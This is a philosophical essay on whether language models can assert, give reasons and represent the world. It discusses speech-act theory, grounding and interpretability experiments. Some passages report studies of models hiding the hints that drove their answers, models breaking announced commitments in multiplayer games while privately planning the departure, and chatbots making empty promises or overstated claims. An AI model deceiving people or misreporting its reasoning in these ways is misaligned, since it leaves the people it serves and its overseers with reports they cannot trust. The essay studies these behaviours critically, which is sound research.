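To take part in giving reasons, a machine would have to be able to assert things, and many philosophers think that language models can't. According to Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and others can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text doesn't meet the first condition, because its function is to produce likely text, whether or not the text is true. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the people who talk to it still can't sanction it.

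Whether that is right depends on what a sanction is. If losing an entitlement is enough, as in Brandom's story about the hut, Ben can impose something like a sanction on the assistant by no longer taking its word about rain. But he can also stop trusting a rain gauge, and nobody would say that he had sanctioned the gauge. For the assistant to count as sanctioned, it would have to respond to its loss of standing, for example by offering better evidence next time or admitting that the camera can't tell rain from spray. Some systems can keep a record of earlier conversations, so whether a system responds in this way has to be investigated case by case.

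Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral argument for the same conclusion. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners. This is a form of respect, and we owe respect in return. We don't owe it to language models, so they aren't cooperative speakers, and Almotahari concludes that they can't assert. But a liar asserts things without caring whether his listener gets them right, so it isn't obvious that assertion requires such care. Anyone who thinks models take part in conversation could also reject the premise that we don't owe them respect.

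In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models can't perform speech acts because they can't learn about causes. Speech acts require understanding other minds, he says, and understanding other minds is a matter of understanding causes. Brandom should agree that speech acts require understanding other minds, since he thinks speakers must keep track of each other's commitments. The claim that language models can't learn about causes is the weakest step, because it is about what any language model could learn rather than how current ones perform.

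*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's theory directly to language models. On its account, the models produce candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. This describes most conversations with chatbots well, but small children start out in much the same position. Adults decide what children's words commit them to, and children grow out of this position as adults begin to accept their corrections. Similarly, the assistant could tell Ben that he has misread the forecast. Whether this counts against his claim depends partly on whether Ben and others let it count, so the asymmetry could shrink without any change in the program.

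*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* asks who is responsible when a chatbot misleads someone. If Ana cancels her picnic because of what the assistant told her, she has a complaint, which ought to be against whoever told her. The paper argues that treating chatbots as proxies for people or companies can't account for this, and that the chatbot itself seems responsible. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

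The company that sells the assistant can be liable for Ana's ruined picnic, but it never told her that it was raining, and it may have had no view about the weather on her street. That supports the paper's case against proxies. If the practice account is right, broadening the notion of responsibility would change the norms that determine what counts as making a claim, not just the way people speak. People couldn't make this change by decree, because a participant has to be able to honour its commitments, or at least take them back.

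*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that a model's circumstances prevent it from keeping. For instance, a chatbot might promise to remind Ana about the washing tomorrow, although nothing will be running then to send the reminder. The promise is empty from the start. Austin would have recognized it as defective, like a bet by someone with no money. In Brandom's terms, the chatbot acts as if it had undertaken a commitment to which it was never entitled. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) finds a similar problem when models state factual claims more strongly than their evidence warrants. Readers may use such a claim as a premise in further reasoning, and the model is never held responsible for what they conclude.

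### Testing a model's stated reasons

If the assistant says that it closed the skylight because of the rain, that should tell us something about when it would have left the skylight open. We can test this by asking a model what change to its input would have changed its answer, then making that change and checking the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) investigates what makes such explanations faithful, meaning true to the model's behaviour. It distinguishes faithfulness from citing the evidence that people would cite, which an explanation could do and still be false of the model.

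Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The results show that a model can argue fluently for an answer while leaving out what changed its answer. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may mention hints more or less often.

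*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict what else it will do. If a model turns down a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, an observer should expect it to approve a similar application from someone with a higher income. The study tested 18 models on about 7,000 two-choice questions. The explanations did help predict the models' behaviour, though there was a good deal of room for improvement.

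The study also compared the models' explanations with those of other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the outside model was stronger. In this respect the models did better than the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, whose reasons resembled outsiders' guesses. The study presents this as a sign that the models have some privileged access to themselves. A more modest explanation is that the same tendencies shape both what a model says about one case and what it does in the next, without the model observing anything about itself.

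The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues looked for influences that a model had reason to leave out, whereas the 2026 study used ordinary variations between cases. Similarly, a person could reliably report how she votes but not whether a flattering remark affected her.

### Testing whether models keep to what they announce

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games for three to five players. In one game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone must accept a loss or everybody suffers a larger one. Every player first has a public announcement, such as "I will volunteer", and then the model privately chooses what to do. If two players have announced that they will volunteer and one backs out, it avoids the loss and nobody is worse off, provided the other keeps to its announcement. If the only player who announced it would volunteer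 backs out, everybody suffers the larger loss. The researchers gave the model every possible combination of announcements five times and used its most frequent choice for each.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and the size of the group made little difference. In the games with two options, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by departing. Another language model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and in most of them found no acknowledgement that the player was going back on its announcement.

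These numbers are weaker evidence about promises than the title suggests. The researchers assigned the announcements to give every model the same situations, so no model had made the promise it broke. There was also no penalty for departing from an announcement. A player who ignored its announcement and chose at random would depart from it half the time with two options and five-sixths of the time with six, so a rate of 56.6% doesn't by itself show whether the announcements had any influence.

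The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had three models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. When it departed from the announcement, its private plan usually already included the departure, in more than 90% of cases under the conditions that produced the most deception. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never do what it announced in another.

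The models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as binding. In mixed groups, this gave some players higher payoffs than others from the first round, and the difference lasted through all ten. People in that position would probably complain or stop believing certain players. The persistent gap suggests that the models that relied on announcements did too little of either to protect themselves. In Brandom's terms, the players had no common score. They shared the English meaning of "I will volunteer", which people had already settled, but they hadn't settled among themselves what saying it would commit them to.

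Such failures don't rule out language models taking part in the practice. People also misstate their reasons, as the shoppers with the stockings did, but they still count as giving reasons, just as someone who breaks a promise, or never meant to keep it, has still made one. If reasons had to be accurate to count, very few people would take part in the practice.

What happens after a mismatch comes to light matters more. Ana took back her claim and put the umbrella away. We could show a model the hint that changed its answer and see whether it withdraws its explanation, and whether the withdrawal affects its next answer. We should also challenge it when it is right. If a chatbot gives up true claims as readily as false ones whenever a user objects, it isn't keeping track of what it is entitled to claim, and its apologies are little evidence that it has recognized a mistake.

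Presumably, the practice works only if announcements match actions to some extent. If a model's announcements had no bearing on its actions in any setting, people would have no basis for treating them as announcements. The models in these experiments are not like that. Some acted as they had announced in one game but not in the next, and when people do that, others still complain that they broke their word.

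## Artificial systems if content is a natural relation

An internal state was active when the assistant closed Ana's skylight and displayed "It's raining". On the natural-relation account, that state was about rain only if it stood in the right relation to rain. It doesn't matter whether Ben was entitled to say so, or whether the assistant would take back its claim when he objected.

The assistant has a camera, so light from the window reaches it. Philosophers have mostly discussed a harder case, a language model that receives and produces only text. Such a model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then transform these vectors. The numbers in each layer are called its activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. It isn't obvious that any of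 these numbers could be about rain and not just about words.

### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad raised an older version of this worry in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads to other strings, and she never seems to get from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that computers of the time, which worked by manipulating symbols, were in the same position. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

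*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023; final version February 2026) asks the same question about vectors. It responds to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its answers might be so good that nobody notices, but it has no experience of coconuts, and its signal for "coconut" doesn't seem to be about them.

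Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is misleading. In their view, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. They argue that some states of language models meet both conditions, so those states would be about the world even if nobody interpreted them. They don't claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

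*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding would at least make error possible, since a state about rain can be wrong about the weather. On a biological theory, even a frog can have states that are wrong in this way, though it understands very little.

### Correlation and chains of speakers

Researchers can often infer facts about the world from a model's activations. For instance, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could estimate where a landmark is, or when an event happened, from the activations that its name produced. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, the models they studied represent places and dates.

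But a state that becomes active when a model reads about rain correlates much better with the word "rain" than with rain. People write about rain on dry days, in novels, and when denying that it is raining. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams considers this a significant hurdle for any theory that relies on correlation. By Dretske's standard, which requires certainty, the state carries information about the text and almost none about the weather. Its content would be something like "this passage mentions rain". If "drizzle" and "umbrella" also activate it, the content becomes a disjunction of words. Correlation also doesn't determine the state's target, that is, whether the model is applying it to the weather outside Ana's window, to the weather in Oslo or to the next word.

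A second candidate is the causal chain that runs from the world through human speakers to the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can have beliefs about it because what they have heard goes back to people who have worked with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in chains like this. They add that the world affects how words are arranged. For example, writers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

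Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever develop this idea most fully in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from externalist theories of meaning, on which what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's theory, somebody gives a person or thing a name, and other speakers pick the name up from one another, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A speaker can therefore refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers worked out these theories with humans in mind and included features that only human speakers need to have. They propose to remove those features, state what remains in more general terms, and apply it to machines.

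Their main example is SmartCredit, a program that classifies loan applicants, including one called Lucie, as "high risk". On their view, what this classification means depends on how the program came to use it, and engineers don't have to find anything inside the program that resembles a definition of risk. To explain how the program can refer to Lucie, they adapt Gareth Evans's idea that a file is about the dominant source of the information in it. If Lucie's file contains two entries that belong to her neighbour, it is still a file about Lucie, and those entries are wrong. To explain how the program can also say *of* Lucie that she is high risk, they appeal to the function of what the program does.

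A critic will ask how to tell which features are merely human. Kripke's speakers intend to keep using a name for the same thing, and a program may have no such intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that intentions are needed because the same words can express different things on different occasions. When Ana says that she is going to the bank, her intention settles whether she means the river. An externalist could reply that a model's activations for "bank" also vary with the surrounding words, and that this difference could settle the meaning instead. That reply seems reasonable for "bank", because people have already given the word both meanings. But a photocopier also passes words on, so if the chain doesn't need intentions, the externalist must explain what else a link requires.

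Another kind of indeterminacy arises because a causal chain has many links. The chain behind the word "rain" includes rain, wet streets, weather reports and many earlier sentences, and the causal chain alone doesn't determine which of these the model's state is about. It is even less clear what lies at the start of the chain for "mathematics" or "democracy". Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves regard finding causal connections as the easy part, because there are so many of them.

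### Matching structures

A street map works partly because distances between its marks match distances between places. Language models contain similar matches. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three models to the colours' positions in a standard three-dimensional colour space. They found a modest but statistically significant match. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had learned only from text.

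Such matches are too common to be enough for representation. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ in shade, and their order from light to dark happens to match the order of the trees outside from short to tall. Nobody would say the shades represent the trees, because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Iwan Williams, who draws on Shea's theory, therefore requires the system to *exploit* the match. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success at some task must depend on how well that structure matches the thing it represents.

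This requirement excludes the trees, but it does not settle the case of the colours, because the way people use colour words has a structure similar to that of the colours themselves. A model that matches one structure will also match the other to some extent. If the model's success depends on matching patterns of words, its match with the colours is only a side effect.

So the content depends on the task. Even when the task is settled, structure alone may not determine which point stands for which thing. A mirror image of a map preserves every distance between places, so distances can't determine whether a mark stands for a place in the east or one in the west.

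Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained on older text still answers "Warsaw". Whether this is a mistake depends on the model's task. The answer is wrong if the task is to say which city is the capital, but right if the task is to predict what people write, since people are still writing "Warsaw".

### What training selects

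Iwan Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, look at a model's training to find out which task it has. This is the fourth candidate, on which a state gets its function from what training kept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also draws on Shea, because his functions don't have to come from biological evolution. It adds that a state's function depends both on what caused the state and on the later parts of the system that use it.

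In the first stage, called pre-training, the model tries to predict the next token in an enormous number of passages. Its error, or loss, on each attempt is

loss = −ln *p*(actual next token),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the next word is "Warsaw" and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If the model gave it only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the loss.

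This formula has no term for truth. If a passage says "The capital of Sweden is Oslo", a model that gave "Stockholm" a high probability has a larger loss than one that favored "Oslo". So Iwan Williams concludes that pre-training reinforces a disposition to continue text in likely ways, whether or not the result is true. On this basis, the target of the model's states is the next token.

Companies then train models further, often by asking people to compare pairs of answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage. They imagine raters who judge answers only by their factual accuracy. States that help the model get facts right then survive *because* they carry information about the world, and carrying that information becomes their function. The model needn't be very accurate for this to work, since a state can have a function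 that it often fails to perform.

But the raters can reward only what they believe is true. In the Polish case, the state behind the answer "Warsaw" could have any of three functions, and the verdict depends on which function it has and on who has heard the news.

| If the function is to help the model | Hardly anyone has heard of the change | Raters have heard, but most people still write "Warsaw" |
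|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | Correct | Correct |
| Get the raters' approval | Correct | Mistaken |
| Name the capital | Mistaken | Mistaken |

This is the same problem as the frog's, because all the rewarded answers won approval, and truth affected the training only through the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that raters mostly approve of true answers because they are true, so that winning approval for a false one is an accident of having fallible raters. That reply is convincing where raters check the facts, but less convincing where they can't and prefer whatever sounds right. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the traditional worry about determinacy as misguided when theories of content are meant to explain how systems work. But in this case, whether the model has made a mistake depends on which of the rival contents is the right one.

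Some training depends on whether an action succeeds, such as a robot picking up a sponge, and not on anybody's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movement together. This training can select states for helping the robot act successfully. They think attaching a body to a language model isn't enough. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke a request for help with a spilled drink into steps, and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new functions.

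The same goes for Ana's assistant. The camera gives its states a causal link to her window, but their functions depend on what its makers rewarded. If they trained it to keep the floor dry, the state that closes the skylight would have the function of responding to falling water near the window, because sprinkler spray wets the floor as rain does. On the sprinkler morning, that state would then have been correct, and only the words on the display would have been wrong.

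### Whether a borrowed link is enough

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that further training is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if a model's intentionality depended on it. The models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. A simple animal can have states with content, and a complicated machine can produce impressive results without any. This reply is fair, because function theorists don't claim that content explains how *well* a system performs.

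Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a more serious objection. Biological theories of content became credible by explaining creatures that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and whatever connection they have with the world comes from the people who rate them. Cojocariu concludes that the models only borrow this connection.

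This objection can't rest only on the fact that people hand out the rewards. A trainer decides when to reward a sniffer dog, but the dog still learns to respond to the drug. However, the dog can smell the drug, whereas the text-only model only ever has words. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people also depend on words when they learn about uranium. But people first learn enough words by dealing with things that they can then learn others from descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on other people's words sets the models apart from living things.

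That difference matters less if content needs only information and selection than if it needs direct contact somewhere in the system's own history, since information can travel through other people. The objection therefore doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière on their own terms, but it does show that someone can consistently defend biological theories while refusing to extend them to text-only models.

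Their second argument doesn't involve raters. There are far more descriptions than situations. A model that stored every possible continuation separately would need enormous storage, whereas one that worked out which situation a text describes could reuse that result for every description of it. Pre-training could therefore favour states that track the situation, because tracking it is an efficient way to predict the next token. They call predicting the next token the model's *proximate* function and tracking the situation an *ultimate* function. They claim only that this happens in limited domains, and whether it does is a question for experiments.

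### Reading a feature and changing it

Experimenters begin with a probe, a small separate program meant to detect a feature from the activations. Engineers could show the assistant a thousand pictures of the window, half taken in the rain, and record its activations each time. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "rain" if the total is positive. Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1 in rain and 1 and 3 in dry weather. With weights of 1 and −1, the totals are 2 and −2, so the probe is right both times.

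This shows that the activations carry information about rain, but the rest of the assistant might not use it. To find out, the engineers change the activations from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 on a rainy day and leave everything else alone. If the skylight now stays open, the assistant was using those activations to decide whether to close it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both steps in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), an influential early study. They trained a small model on lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. They never gave it the board or the rules. A fairly flexible probe could still predict the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same network before training.

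The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would report a disc of the other colour, and checked which moves the model predicted were legal. Measured against the altered board, its predictions had 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. The method also worked for boards that couldn't come up in a real game. This is good evidence for the efficiency argument, at least in a game with exact rules.

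Results are less consistent for facts about the world. Iwan Williams discusses a 2024 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who gave models questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after an example about France. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that shifted its tendency from answering "Poland" to answering "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

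Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic carried out a more elaborate test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To find out whether it had memorized the answer, "Austin", or first identified the state as Texas, they built a simplified stand-in for the model whose calculations used 30 million features, most of them inactive at any one time. They labelled one group of features "Texas". When they suppressed these in the original model and put in features labelled "California", taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". By their estimate, the method gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the sentences and questions they tried.

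*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, is less encouraging. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted well where the planets would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A model that had already been tracking forces should have done this well. Instead, this model's predictions implied laws of gravity that made no physical sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another. In a similar test, they trained Othello models to reconstruct the board. When a model got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one.

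This doesn't contradict what Li and colleagues found, because a probe can detect information that a model doesn't tend to use for a new task. But it suggests that some of the models' states are about which moves can come next rather than the board. If so, those states represent something closer to the next token.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's Texas features with California features, and its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This showed that the features were part of how the model got from Dallas to Austin, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. It is also strong evidence against the idea that the model had simply memorized the sentence.

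Changing the activations so that the model answers "Sacramento" doesn't settle whether the original features are about Texas or about the word "Texas" and the words that tend to appear with it. The second view also predicts the new answer, since people who write about California's capital write "Sacramento". A case in which the facts differ from what people have written doesn't settle the question either. If Poland secretly moved its capital, the model would answer "Warsaw" on both views. The views differ only on whether that answer is a mistake, which no change to the activations can show.

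Interventions can also mislead. A large change may push a network into a state it would never enter by itself, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this problem by copying activations that the model produced for another sentence, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Oakland sentence.

A theorist who appeals to history faces a further limit, because probes and interventions would give the same results for two models with identical settings but different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that went through both stages of training and another that had only pre-training but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ended up with the same settings. On their view, some states of the first model are about the world and the matching states of the second are not, because nothing selected the second model's states for tracking facts.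 They say something similar about a model that got all its settings by chance, the machine counterpart of Swampman, though even a little further training would start to give it functions.

If that is right, an engineer who wants to know what a state represents has to study the training records as well as the network. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the training records are the wrong place to look, because a system has whatever function people design, deploy or use it for, and a part's function is whatever it does to help the system perform that function. The designers don't have to know about the part. Roman builders, for example, knew nothing about the mineral crystals that make their concrete last unusually well in seawater, but the crystals still had the function of resisting fractures. In the same way, if people use a chatbot to answer factual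 questions, a state that helps by carrying information about Poland has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

This proposal gives a definite target. A chatbot that people use for factual questions is wrong about the capital, however it was trained. The two identical models have the same contents if people use them in the same way. But the content can change when the use does. If a linguist uses the same model to study which words Poles write, the state behind "Warsaw" has a different function and is not mistaken. The proposal also explains the content of a machine's states by what people intend, and intentions themselves have content. A naturalist can accept this for machines only after explaining the content of human intentions in some other way.

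### Who chooses the label

Lindsey and colleagues named the features they found by looking at the passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely, and they grouped features that seemed to belong together. The label "Texas" made sense of both the passages and the words. Cash's charge against function theorists applies here too. Someone thinking of Texas has a good reason to answer "Austin", so a follower of Cash will say that the researchers chose the label because it makes the output reasonable.

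*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives this objection some support, although it aims to find the right kind of function. It observes that researchers attribute contents to a model's states to predict its failures, correct its behaviour and make it more useful. They choose labels based partly on what people want from the model.

The naturalist can again reply that how researchers arrive at a label doesn't determine what makes it correct, and the Othello experiments support this. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether each disc was black or white, which is how a person watching the game would describe it, and the simplest probes did badly. Simple probes worked when Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained them to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had to predict moves for both sides, so switching perspective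 every turn was useful to it. Both labels make the model's moves look reasonable. If that were enough to make a label correct, simple probes should have worked equally well with both.

Newer methods take some of the choice away from researchers. In one, a language model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, whether or not they would make the output reasonable. But even if the reconstruction is good, the words may not mean to the models what they mean to Ana, because two models trained together could come to use some words as a code.

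So the reply succeeds against the claim that labels record only what people find reasonable. But it doesn't help us choose between "Texas" and "the word 'Texas'", because both predict the same results. To choose between them, the naturalist has to appeal to a function and show that training selected the state for tracking the place. If the only reason to choose the place is that people want true answers about places, then Cash is right about that choice.

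The labels might also all be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that training gives models contents that match no human concept, since a model may track whatever helps it predict, whether or not people have a word for it. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) takes its title from this possibility and from the further one that machine states get their content in a different way from human thoughts. A naturalist can accept that a state has a content nobody will ever be able to put into words, but Cash can't easily do so, because on his account a state has a content only if someone could be entitled to attribute it.
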